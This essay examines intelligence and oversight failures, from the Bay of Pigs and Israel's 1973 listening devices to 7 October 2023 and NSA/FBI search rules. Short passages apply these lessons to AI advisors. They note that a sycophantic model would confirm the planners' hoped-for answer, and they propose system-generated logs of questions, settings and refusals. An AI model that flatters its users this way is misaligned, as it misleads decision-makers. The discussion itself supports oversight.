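Laboratory studies avoid the problem of hindsight, though students discussing an invented problem have much less at stake. They suggest that Janis was more right about leaders than about cohesion. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leaders pushed their own solutions. It made no difference whether the members already knew each other. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that directive leaders reduced the number of options a group discussed, but that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of less cohesive ones. Won-Woo Park's larger test in 2000 also supported very little of the full model.

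The two Cuban cases fit this pattern. Kennedy's advisers had worked together for less than three months when he approved the Bay of Pigs landing. By the missile crisis of October 1962, many of the same people had worked together for another eighteen months, so the group was, if anything, closer when it performed better. Amory believed that a team with a year and a half in office would never have let the 1961 plan go ahead.

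Declassified documents and later memoirs also weaken Janis's account of a president who went along with his group. Kennedy doubted the plan from the start and kept sending it back for revision. But he worried that stopping it would hurt him politically. If he disbanded the brigade, the exiles would talk, and his opponents would say he had thrown away Eisenhower's chance to free Cuba. The Cuba Study Group's *Meeting with President on May 16, 1961* (1961) attributes the pressure for approval to the need to use the brigade quickly or disband it, a pressure that a president working alone would also have felt.

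Some of the evidence from lower levels of government does look like a group losing its judgment. In *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998), the psychologist Bertram Raven proposes a "runaway norm", in which a group's shared attitude keeps escalating. Kirkpatrick had the impression that the operation "took on a life of its own". Its budget grew from $4.4 million to more than $46 million. The officers on loan from the military lost interest in the exile politicians who were supposed to govern Cuba afterwards. But this happened mainly among the CIA's planners, whereas Janis's theory was about the president's advisers.

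### When planners judge their own plan

Kirkpatrick's simpler explanation was that the officers interpreting the intelligence were too deeply involved in preparing the invasion to be altogether objective. He thought this had strongly influenced their conclusion that a landing would trigger an uprising. In September 1960 the project had set up an intelligence unit of four officers inside the section preparing the invasion, under a Marine colonel, Jack Hawkins. The unit received reports from across the government and interpreted them for the invasion plans. Kirkpatrick thought a disinterested senior analyst should have done the job.

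Four days before the landing, Washington asked Hawkins, the officer who had led the military planning, for a final evaluation of the brigade. He replied that he was now more confident that it could succeed in its first battles and achieve "the ultimate objective of Castro's overthrow". According to the State Department, his telegram largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts.

This explanation doesn't require the planners to have liked each other or feared disagreement. An honest officer who has spent months preparing a landing will tend to read an ambiguous report about resistance as good news, whether alone or in a meeting. The explanation also supports the remedy Kirkpatrick recommended, which was to require the Board of National Estimates, or a body equally separate from covert operations, to evaluate every such plan using all available intelligence.

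The Cuba Study Group did not accept that bad intelligence had contributed significantly to the defeat. It blamed the shortage of ammunition, which it traced to the restrictions on air strikes. Some planners argued that their theory of an uprising had never been fairly tested, because the brigade lost too quickly. Kirkpatrick answered that Castro had arrested tens of thousands of suspects as soon as the first bombs fell. The study group itself accepted that these measures had made a coordinated uprising impossible.

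Neither inquiry was likely to be neutral. Taylor's four-member group included Dulles, whose agency had run the operation, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, one of the Joint Chiefs who had reviewed it. Kirkpatrick examined only the CIA's conduct, so he was bound to place the blame there, and some colleagues thought he resented Bissell for getting a job he had wanted. According to an article published by the CIA, his report angered the few senior officers allowed to read it. Bissell's side wrote a long rebuttal. Still, the documents support Kirkpatrick's main point, that the prediction of a Cuban uprising came from the people who needed one.

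His explanation has one important gap, because outsiders did review the plan and didn't stop it. The Joint Chiefs wrote in February that the Trinidad version had a "fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who worked on that review, later said that "fair" had meant about three chances in ten, but the paper gave no number. Some years earlier, Amory had tired of such adjectives in estimates of Soviet missiles and suggested using numbers instead. In March the Chiefs said they still preferred Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs, but senior civilians apparently missed this. The Chiefs later explained that they had regarded the operation as the CIA's. Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to a meeting on 4 April, where Fulbright spoke against the landing and the other advisers supported it.

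An independent reviewer is therefore of little use without a duty to give a clear verdict and a way to get it to the decision-maker. McCone partly addressed this. Amory recalled that under McCone the CIA attempted no large operation without asking the analysts whether the agents it claimed to have could really bring down a government.

### Two teams and one model

If Hawkins's section alone had had access to an AI advisor, it would probably have asked how soon Castro would become too strong to overthrow, and received a sound answer. It might never have asked whether Cubans would join the invaders, or might have phrased the question to invite a yes, which a sycophantic model would have given. People with no stake in the plan should therefore also have access to the advisor, and they need to be able to ask it their own questions and see what the planners asked.

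This need not make the list much longer. ExComm kept its secret for almost a week while its members argued for opposing plans from the same photographs. An organisation could copy this by giving the advisor to two small teams, one to argue for a plan and one to argue against it. Both teams would still get the same errors from the model, much as both sides of ExComm were unaware of the short-range nuclear weapons. At least one team would therefore need evidence from another source.

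## Israel in 1973: one man in charge of the listening devices

The planners of the Bay of Pigs landing controlled how President Kennedy saw the intelligence on Cuba, but in Israel in October 1973, one general controlled whether an important source produced any intelligence at all. He kept it off for most of the week before the war, while his superiors apparently believed it was on.

The war began on 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, with surprise attacks by Egypt across the Suez Canal and by Syria on the Golan Heights. Barely 1,000 Israeli soldiers held the line along the canal against some 100,000 Egyptians, according to *40 Years Later* (Opall-Rome, 2013). Israel's army depended on its reservists, and the government had not called them up in time. Israel eventually drove the attackers back, but 2,656 Israelis died.

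Much of what the public knows about that week comes from the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974). The cabinet set it up in November 1973 to examine the warnings Israel had received and officials' decisions about them. Forty years after the war, Israel released the testimony of several of the commission's main witnesses.

### The "insurance policy"

Israeli military intelligence called its most secret listening devices in Egypt the "special means of collection". The few leaders who knew about them called them Israel's insurance policy. Israel still keeps their design secret. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* quotes the American journalist Howard Blum, who described battery-powered bugs on telephone and cable lines buried in the sand outside Cairo. In his account, when operators sent a signal, the bugs picked up calls and conversations in the rooms where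 the telephones stood. Sefi Ben Yosef, a veteran who says he worked with the devices, thinks most people who write about them don't know what they were.

Using the listening devices was risky. Their batteries ran down, and replacing them meant sending commandos into Egypt. If the Egyptians found a device, they could remove it or feed it false information.

The devices earned their reputation in May 1973, when a large Egyptian exercise led Israel to prepare for war. They correctly indicated that it was only an exercise. Senior commanders concluded that the devices would give them at least 48 hours' warning of a real attack, which was enough time to call up the reserves. But recognising one false alarm was weak evidence that the devices could detect an attack Egypt was trying to hide.

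That summer Egypt found some Israeli equipment. Uri Bar-Joseph, a professor of international relations at Haifa University, writes that one of the devices "accidentally fell into Egypt's hands", in a passage quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), but Israel Hayom reports that the equipment was not directly linked to the special means. According to both accounts, the army cut back its use of the devices as a result, and only the head of military intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, could authorise switching them on. From June they ran only for maintenance tests of a few hours every few weeks.

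Zeira was therefore the gatekeeper for the devices. He was also responsible for estimating whether Egypt would attack, because military intelligence was then the only Israeli agency that produced such analysis. He judged war unlikely, and he also decided whether to use the devices, which were the best available check on that judgement.

### The conception

Zeira's estimate relied on what Israelis later called the "conception", a fixed belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had both Scud missiles, to deter Israel from striking deep inside Egypt, and long-range aircraft that could destroy the Israeli air force. Zeira said in 2013 that he had inherited this idea and believed it.

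The reasoning made sense if Egypt wanted to reconquer all of the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, but Egypt had a smaller aim. *7 October* (Bar, 2024), a study by a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, describes the plan as holding the banks of the canal and waiting for a ceasefire, which would be enough to erase the humiliation of 1967. Israeli intelligence ignored the information it had about this aim.

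The conception also affected which evidence survived. Brigadier General Yoel Ben Porat, who commanded the signals intelligence unit in 1973, later searched for reports that contradicted it. He told Bar that officers had judged most of them unreliable and so had not filed them. An analyst who tested the conception against the files would have found them full of support for it.

Egypt had also massed troops in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973 without attacking. Zeira told the commission that an officer who sees this for the fourth time takes it for a drill. The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had warned of war in May, and the army had called up some reservists for nothing.

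Some officers did disagree. The ynet obituary *Aviezer Yaari, IDF general rebuked over Yom Kippur War warning* reports that Yaari warned of an attack days beforehand and was reprimanded for contradicting the official assessment. But fear of Zeira doesn't fully explain why others stayed silent. Ephraim Lapid, then deputy head of the collection department, remembered meetings where a milder chairman asked whether anyone disagreed and no one raised a hand.

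### The week before the war

On Monday 1 October, Egypt began another large exercise, this time to hide its preparations for an attack. Colonel Menachem Digli, who headed the collection department, told the commission that he had asked Zeira to turn on the devices two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday. Bar-Joseph says that Ben Porat and the head of research, Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev, pressed for it too.

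Digli did not think war was coming, but he thought the situation was unusual enough to justify using the devices, according to testimony reported in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*. Egypt was holding a huge exercise, and Syria had more forces ready than at any time since 1967. Zeira kept refusing. A junior officer in the department remembered that when Digli made a formal case on the Thursday, Zeira shouted that he would decide when to activate the devices.

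Zeira's superiors seem not to have known about this argument. Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, told Ben Porat after the war that he had asked Zeira twice that week whether all the sources were in use, and that Zeira had said yes. Elazar knew what the devices could do, so he took the lack of warnings from them as a sign that all was well.

During the night of 4 October, the Soviet Union evacuated its experts and their families from Egypt and Syria. Zeira called this the most serious sign so far, but he still did not expect an attack. The next morning the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked him whether there was any unusual chatter on the Egyptian lines. Zeira replied that it was "totally quiet".

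Digli testified that Zeira finally let him switch the devices on that Friday night. Ginsburg, in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, puts this at midnight, 14 hours before the war began. At 3:50 am a call from her military secretary woke the prime minister, Golda Meir. The head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, had met an Egyptian source in London, Ashraf Marwan, who was a close adviser to Egypt's president. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* summarises Zamir's message as a warning of a combined attack that evening. This clear warning from a spy gave Israel about ten hours instead of 48.

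### How silence affected the call-up

Dayan told the commission he had believed that Egypt could not prepare a war without Israel knowing, and that this belief depended to a large extent on the devices being active. Bar-Joseph (2013), in *The "Special Means of Collection"*, says the "missing link" between Israel's wealth of information and its failure to mobilise in time was the confusion over whether the devices were on. In his view, the leaders' faith in the devices also made the other warnings look less alarming.

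Some invented numbers show how much the confusion could matter. Suppose Elazar thought there was a 20% chance of war, and that the devices, running all week, had an 80% chance of picking up signs of a real attack and never gave false alarms. A week of silence from working devices should have lowered his estimate to about 5%. Silence from devices that were off should have left it at 20%. If the devices ran for just one night, with a 20% chance of picking up signs of a real attack, silence should have lowered it to about 17%. Elazar needed to know how long the devices had been on, as well as whether they had picked anything up.

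The delay had other causes besides the devices. By letting the other side strike first, Israel could show the great powers that it had not started the war. An election was also a few weeks away. Dayan blamed Elazar for not insisting on a call-up, telling the commission, "He's not my personal driver."

### Whether Zeira misled his superiors

Bar-Joseph believes that Zeira knew Dayan and Elazar thought the devices were working and chose not to correct them. He calls Zeira's motive a mystery that is unlikely to be fully solved. A psychological study of Zeira suggests that he had little tolerance for ambiguity and great confidence in Israel's military superiority.

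Zeira, who died in November 2025 aged 97, denied that the devices had been off when it mattered. He told Israel Hayom that he had a document from the operator showing that they ran for more than nine hours, from Thursday night until 11 am on Friday, and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis supports him, citing a telegram to Digli on Friday afternoon that listed the lines the operator had listened to. But Colonel Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated the devices, says Zeira authorised only a technical check that night, with the results due at his home by 6 am. If so, the devices had been off for at least three hours when Zeira told Dayan that all was quiet. Zeira replied that a technical check takes fifteen minutes.

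Bar-Joseph thinks a fault left one device running for several hours after the check, which could reconcile Zeira's document with Langotsky's memory. Either way, if Zeira did tell Elazar earlier in the week that every source was in use, nine hours starting on Thursday night can't justify that claim.

Adam Raz, who researched the affair at Tel Aviv University, agrees that Zeira misled people, but argues in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice, but the Hands are the Hands* that Dayan knew the devices were off and that this suited his policy. In Raz's account, Dayan wanted Egypt and Syria to attack first, so that Israel could stop them at a new defensive line and break the political deadlock. He believed the regular army could hold out alone for the first few days, so he had no need to know the exact hour of the attack. Raz thinks Meir and Elazar did not get the information because they opposed this policy.

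Raz's theory gives Zeira a motive, which Bar-Joseph's account lacks. But the fact that a policy would have benefited from Dayan's knowing is not evidence that he knew. Dayan testified that he had been absolutely certain the devices were on, and he seemed surprised when he heard what Digli had said, though he had an obvious reason to present himself as deceived. Bar-Joseph's account requires fewer people to have lied and seems more likely on the public evidence.

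### What the testimony settles

Zeira confirmed to the commission that he had refused Digli's requests and had not consulted Elazar about them. He explained that he did not usually pass responsibility upwards. He added that he had a duty to report only to Elazar, so what the prime minister or defence minister knew was not his concern. A commission member told him this was "a matter of life and death".

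Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, held the same false belief as Dayan and Elazar. He testified that he had been "completely certain" that all the devices were on all the time, and that he learned otherwise from the commission's questions.

It is unclear exactly what Zeira told Dayan. When a member of the commission put the "quiet" answer to him, Zeira said he had replied to the question without referring to the special devices. The published minutes omit part of his explanation. If he was telling the truth, he may have said nothing false, but Dayan would still have come away with the wrong idea.

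The biggest gap in the evidence is what the devices would have heard. Uri Naaman, the junior officer who remembered the shouting, says that once the devices were on, they confirmed that Egypt was preparing for real war. Zeira testified that they gave no sign of it until the war started. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, thinks turning them on earlier would have changed nothing, because Israel already had enough evidence and Zeira had dismissed it. Kipnis adds that Egypt knew Israel was listening and sent the final order by hand in paper envelopes. These are good reasons to doubt that the devices would have prevented the surprise, but they also make the leaders' trust in the devices' silence look even less justified.

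Zeira testified that the devices were his insurance in case his research staff were wrong, and that he would switch them on in "a situation of uncertainty". For most of that week he felt no uncertainty, so he saw no reason to take the risk. A rule like this fails when the check is most needed, because a gatekeeper who is confident but wrong won't think to use it.

### The devil's advocate unit

In April 1974 the commission called for the dismissal of Elazar, Zeira and four other officers. Meir resigned about a week later. The commission also wanted to end military intelligence's dominance over national estimates. Its proposals included appointing someone from outside the army as the prime minister's intelligence adviser and creating a separate analysis unit in the Mossad (Roll, 2025, *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*). Most of the proposals did not lead to lasting change.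 Zamir blamed resistance from military intelligence and rivalry among ministers.

One change that did survive was a small unit inside military intelligence whose job was to argue against the prevailing view. Its name, Ipcha Mistabra, means roughly "the opposite is true". Making disagreement a job was a sensible response to 1973, when officers risked a reprimand for disagreeing. But Bar writes that the army gradually reduced the unit's size and its commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance by October 2023.

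On 7 October 2023 about 5,000 gunmen from Gaza, led by the Palestinian group Hamas, broke into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The unit's head had warned four times in late September that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report about a letter he wrote in December 2023. He said he had sent two papers to decision-makers in the army and the government, on 21 and 26 September, and had made the case at two intelligence meetings, one of them in front of the head of military intelligence.

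He wrote this account after the attack. His argument was that Hamas would act because Israel was improving its relations with Saudi Arabia and because the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The extracts in the report include no prediction of an invasion and no date. Still, he challenged the right assumption and failed to change the minds of the people who needed to hear it.

### The dissenters who had the plan

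Other people had much more specific evidence. Israeli intelligence first found Hamas's plan for a mass attack, which it called Jericho Wall, in 2018 and obtained a detailed version in 2022. Most senior officers saw it as a long-term ambition. According to ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, a 2026 report on an inquiry led by retired general Roni Numa, only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry it out.

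One of them, known as "V", emailed senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack to say that Hamas had rehearsed the plan and that it was no longer just on paper. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes a lieutenant colonel's reply to her warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." Bar reports that her superiors finally agreed on 28 September to discuss her findings "after the holidays", but Hamas attacked before the discussion took place.

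V had the plan but could not get her warnings past her own superiors to the leadership. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, took up his post in January 2023 and did not learn of the plan until late October, after the war had begun. The devil's advocate could reach the leadership but argued mainly from politics.

In the weeks before the attack, the army also set up "red teams", temporary groups that challenge assumptions, to question the view that Hamas was deterred. At the end of September the teams largely agreed with that view, in the same days that the devil's advocate was disputing it.

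The army published its first official account in February 2025. BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians, first report on 7 October attack* quotes its finding that there was "no deep discussion" of the question "What if we are wrong?" In the months before the attack, some intelligence staff had begun to see Jericho Wall as a concrete plan, but nobody brought this assessment to senior military intelligence officers. The desire to protect valuable sources was also one reason the army failed to raise the alert just before the attack. Zeira had a similar worry about the listening devices fifty years earlier.

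*The verdict is clear* (Shoval, 2025) records the criticism that the chief of staff who oversaw these inquiries was in effect investigating himself. His successor appointed an outside panel to review them. JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports that the panel concluded existing intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". Numa's inquiry was still under way in July 2026, and it covers only the army, not the politicians.

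In 2023, analysts each pulled what seemed relevant from a huge shared store of intelligence, and no single person controlled access to it. Bar thinks this system made the problem worse, because people were unlikely to pull reports that contradicted what they already believed. The detailed plan was in the store, but the right people did not look for it.

### Seeing whether anyone asked

Elazar asked the right question in 1973, but the only person he could ask was the one who had made the decision. A simple log of when and for how long the devices had been on, and on which lines, would have let him check for himself. The log would have been much less sensitive than the intercepts, so he could have had it without seeing any more of them. It should also have recorded refused requests, because Digli's first few would have shown Elazar that the officers responsible for collection were worried.

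Leaders who rely on a restricted AI advisor could be misled in a similar way. If an aide reports that the model found no sign of an attack, a minister may not know whether anyone asked it about one. The aide might have used an access tier that blocks questions about weapons, or given the model only last month's reports. A filter might have passed the question to a weaker model, as Anthropic's does with some questions to Fable. The minister should be able to look up the question, the model and its settings, the material it could search, and anything it refused to answer. That record should come directly from the system, since an aide who didn't use the model may not admit it.

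## NSA and FBI databases: rules about what may be searched

In October 1973 Israel's chief of staff had no log showing how long the listening devices in Egypt had been running. American agencies, by contrast, have had to keep detailed records of how their staff use some databases, and judges, inspectors and an oversight board have spent years examining those records. The two most disputed databases are the American telephone records that the National Security Agency (NSA) kept until 2015, and the messages that the government collects under a law called Section 702, some of which the FBI can search. Both contained information about huge numbers of people whom nobody suspected of anything, so the most important limits were on what staff could search for.

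### A telephone number and a reason

From May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears in secret the government's requests for intelligence surveillance, ordered telephone companies to give the NSA daily records of their customers' calls. The records showed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anybody said. The NSA kept them for five years. The court allowed this on condition that the agency searched the records only in a narrow way.

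An analyst had to start each search from a particular phone number, and there had to be a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was connected with a terrorist group named in the court's order. The suspicion had to rest on specific facts that the analyst could write down, which is more than a hunch but less than the police need for a warrant. A designated official, one of 22 by 2014, had to approve the number. If an American used it, NSA lawyers also checked that the suspicion didn't rest only on speech or other activity that the Constitution protects.

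The NSA searched for fewer than 300 numbers in 2012. But the rule limited which numbers analysts could start from much more than how far they could follow the contacts. They could look at an approved number's contacts, at the contacts of those contacts, and one step beyond that. If every phone had 75 contacts and none overlapped, one approved number would lead to 5,625 phones at the second step and 421,875 at the third. President Obama cut the limit to two steps in January 2014.

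### An alert list that nobody fully understood

The NSA broke the suspicion rule every day for more than two and a half years. Its computers compared each day's new records with an alert list, so that analysts would learn quickly if a number of interest had been in contact with someone in the United States. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers found out how the list worked and told the court. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11%, had met the suspicion standard, although the NSA had assured the court that all of them did. The agency was following the others under different rules.

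Analysts were supposed to get approval before following up a match, but the NSA argued that this rule covered only its stored archive, not newly arrived records. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". More believably, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person fully understood the system technically, and that the officials who prepared the reports to the court had not agreed on what their terms meant.

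Other staff had broken the rule by hand. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the telephone records with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had approved. They didn't know they were searching this database.

In March 2009 Walton concluded that the NSA had violated the rule so often that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". For the next six months the agency had to ask the court to approve each number, except when a life was in immediate danger. That February the NSA had installed a software lock that blocked any analyst's search starting from an unapproved number. The lock could not check whether an official's suspicion was reasonable, but with it analysts no longer had to remember which rules applied to the database they were using.

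### What the phone records were worth

Edward Snowden's disclosures made the programme public in June 2013, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed it. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the programme had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

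Three of the board's five members concluded that the programme had no proper legal basis and should end. The two dissenters thought the board had measured the programme's value too narrowly, because records that show no American connection to a plot can help investigators decide where to look. They have a point, but the benefit is modest for a database that covered so much of the population. In 2015 Congress stopped the NSA from storing the records in bulk and left them with the telephone companies.

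### Staff who looked up people they knew

In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, told the Senate about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's eavesdropping systems. Many involved partners or acquaintances. The cases concerned the NSA's wider collection, much of it foreign, not specifically the telephone records.

One member of the military looked up six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and said he had wanted to practise. A review of the search logs caught him four days later. A civilian employee listened to the calls of several foreign women over about five years, and the agency found out only because one of them suspected it and told another government employee. In a third case, a woman with access confessed that she had targeted a foreign number she found in her husband's phone because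 she thought he was unfaithful.

Officials said at the time that most of the cases were discovered because employees reported themselves, sometimes during the lie-detector tests that staff take to keep their clearances. Twelve is therefore a minimum. The man the log review caught had used addresses that were easy to connect with him, but an auditor who sees only an unfamiliar foreign number may have no reason to be suspicious.

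### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets the government collect the contents of messages as well as records of them. The targets must be foreigners believed to be abroad. The government doesn't need a court order for each target, but the surveillance court reviews its general procedures every year. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the message goes into the database too.

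The FBI receives the messages of only about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its open national security investigations. FBI staff may search these messages for an American's name, telephone number or email address only if they are trying to find foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make finding it reasonably likely, and design the search to avoid pulling in other material.

FBI staff often ignored or misunderstood this standard. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopaedia article, reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, and quotes the court's description of "persistent and widespread violations". Those searched for included Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, journalists, members of Congress and victims of crime. In one case an analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional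 campaign because foreigners might have been trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers later found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence.

Many improper searches happened because the FBI's search system covered several databases at once and included Section 702 messages unless the user opted out. Somebody running a routine check could therefore search intercepted messages without meaning to, much as the 31 NSA analysts had in 2008.

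### Opting in, giving reasons and getting approval

In summer 2021 the FBI reversed the default, so that users had to opt in to search Section 702 messages. It also required a lawyer to approve any batch job (a set of searches run together for a common reason) with 100 or more terms. The FBI added further steps over the next three years, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which the board's staff wrote and its members did not vote on.

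At first, staff who searched for an American did not have to write down their reasons until they wanted to read the contents of the messages they found. From September 2023 they had to do so before searching. At the same time, the FBI extended the requirement for a lawyer's approval to every batch job. A single bad decision in a batch can affect thousands of people, and batch jobs had produced tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. Reviewers have found only a few since September 2023.

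The FBI's deputy director must now approve searches for politicians or journalists, and a lawyer must approve searches for religious figures. In April 2024 Congress put most of these rules into law and added that a supervisor or lawyer must approve every search for an American in advance, except in an emergency. Political appointees may not approve these searches. FBI auditors and the Justice Department both check every one afterwards. Staff who make careless mistakes face retraining and can lose access or be moved to other work. The FBI's Inspection Division investigates deliberate misuse, such as looking up a romantic interest.

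### Why the count fell

The number of search terms that the FBI counts has fallen by more than 99% since 2021. This table's figures for 2021 and 2022 come from The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year*, and the later ones come from ODNI.

| Year to November | Search terms about Americans | Change | Main new rules during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | | Opt-in; lawyers approve large batch jobs |
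| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% | Approval for sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% | Penalties; reasons before searching; lawyers approve all batch jobs |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% | Approval and audit of every search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% | |

These are counts of distinct search terms. Ten searches for the same email address count once, but one person's name, passport number and two email addresses count as four. Some of the "Americans" are companies. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50.

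The FBI began leaving out repeated searches when it reported its figures for 2022, but this explains very little of the fall from 2021. With repeats included, the total fell about 94%, from about 3.39 million in 2021 to around 200,000 in 2022, compared with about 96% without them.

A single employee had a much larger effect by running several huge batch jobs in the first half of 2021 to find possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat to critical infrastructure. According to the board's staff, these jobs made up almost all of the 3.2 million searches in those six months. The 93% drop between the first and second halves of 2021 is therefore weak evidence of the new default's effect. A better starting point is 2020, when ODNI's count, without repeats, was about 853,000. That count still fell 86% by 2022. The opt-in default and the limit on batch jobs are the most likely causes, though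 the figures don't show how much each contributed.

After that, the need to explain and defend each search seems to have mattered more. Nobody has studied the reasons systematically, but the Justice Department suggested three to the board's staff: the paperwork, fatigue from constant audits, and fear of punishment for an honest mistake. The fall in batch jobs supports this. The FBI approved 62 in the year to November 2023 and 13 in the next, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

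Most of the rise in 2025 may also come from batch jobs. Searches in these jobs grew from 673 to 3,486, a larger increase than in the total, although the batch figure may include repeats. Searches for evidence that prosecutors might owe to defendants grew from 113 to 1,081. The FBI runs most of these in batches, and they can help the person whose name is searched.

### Fewer mistakes, and perhaps some missed threats

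The share of searches that broke the standard was already small once the FBI had changed the default. About 1.8% failed in samples that the court described in April 2023. The figure rose to 4.2% a year later and fell to 0.9% by March 2025. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), reports that 98.9% of audited searches about Americans complied, so 1.1% did not. Applying the 1.8% rate to all searches in 2022 gives about 2,100 bad ones, and applying the 1.1% rate to those in 2025 gives about 80. Most of the improvement therefore came from searching less often. This comparison is very rough because the earlier samples came from selected offices and included searches about foreigners.

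Some of the searches that staff no longer run were probably justified. The Justice Department has heard that some staff now read through messages by hand to avoid running a search. This is slow and may well expose them to more private messages than a good search would. The board's staff also worry that the FBI could miss a link between a foreign plotter and someone in the United States. Neither they nor the department's inspector general identified a threat that the FBI had missed for this reason, though missed threats are hard to count.

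The inspector general found in October 2025 that the widespread improper searching had stopped. But the review covered only one year, so the inspector general could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

### Searches that nobody counted

The audits cover only searches that the FBI recorded as about Americans. In autumn 2024 the government reported 2,275 of these, and 56 that staff had wrongly recorded as not about Americans. A filter in one of the FBI's main systems created a more serious gap. After a search, a user could open a list of everyone who had been in contact with a target, pick a name, and read that person's messages. The FBI treated this as sorting results it already had, so it didn't ask for a reason or approval and didn't log or count the use.

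The filter had existed since 2014. A Justice Department reviewer noticed it in August 2024, and in February 2025 the department decided that each use was a new search. The FBI switched the filter off, then later brought it back with the usual prompts and logging.

The board's staff think the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter almost always returned messages that the first search had already found. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* is much more critical, and argues that the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is unknown. The critics are right about the number. A user could start with a proper search for a foreign target and then filter the results for an American whom nobody had approved as a search term. But the filter existed throughout the years in the table, so it can explain the fall only if staff used it more as ordinary searches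 became harder, which nobody can check without a log.

The NSA has this problem too. The court's 2025 opinion describes an NSA system that can automatically search Section 702 messages for telephone numbers and email addresses that the agency is following under a presidential order. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the surveillance law does, and the system did not check that each search met the law's stricter standard. The system closely resembles the alert list of 2009. The government told the court that NSA policies kept the searches within the law in practice. The court was not fully persuaded and asked for more information.

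In March 2026 the court approved Section 702 collection for another year but again objected to some of the tools analysts use to process messages, according to a *New York Times* report cited by The American Prospect (2026). The government has not published the ruling.

### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Congress had tried to extend it temporarily, but members of both parties opposed this, according to Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). President Trump had made renewal harder by choosing Bill Pulte, a political ally with a background in mortgages, to lead ODNI for a time. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a collapse in Democratic support after that. Members of Congress are asked to rely on officials to approve each other's searches, so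 they have good reason to care who is in charge of those officials.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that collection continues under existing court orders until they expire, which for the order of March 2026 is 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 it had such orders for about 606 targets, compared with almost 350,000 targets under Section 702.

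In November the heads of ODNI, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Some members wanted to attach the restoration to the annual defence bill, but this was still undecided on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a round-up by the anoni.net community. More than 25 civil society groups objected to that plan. They want Congress to require a warrant or other court order before anyone searches the database for an American's private messages. A similar proposal failed in the House by one vote in 2024.

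### Whether a judge should approve each search

Supporters of a warrant rule argue that the government collects messages without a warrant by saying that it is targeting foreigners, and then uses them to investigate Americans. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching the database is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. A lower court later ruled that the searches in that case had been unconstitutional.

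Opponents reply that the government may read what it already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the database to tax returns, which the FBI can obtain from the tax authority without a warrant. It adds that the surveillance court has held four times that searching the database is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The comparison is not very convincing, because taxpayers know they are giving the government their returns. The courts disagree, however, so the constitutional question is still open.

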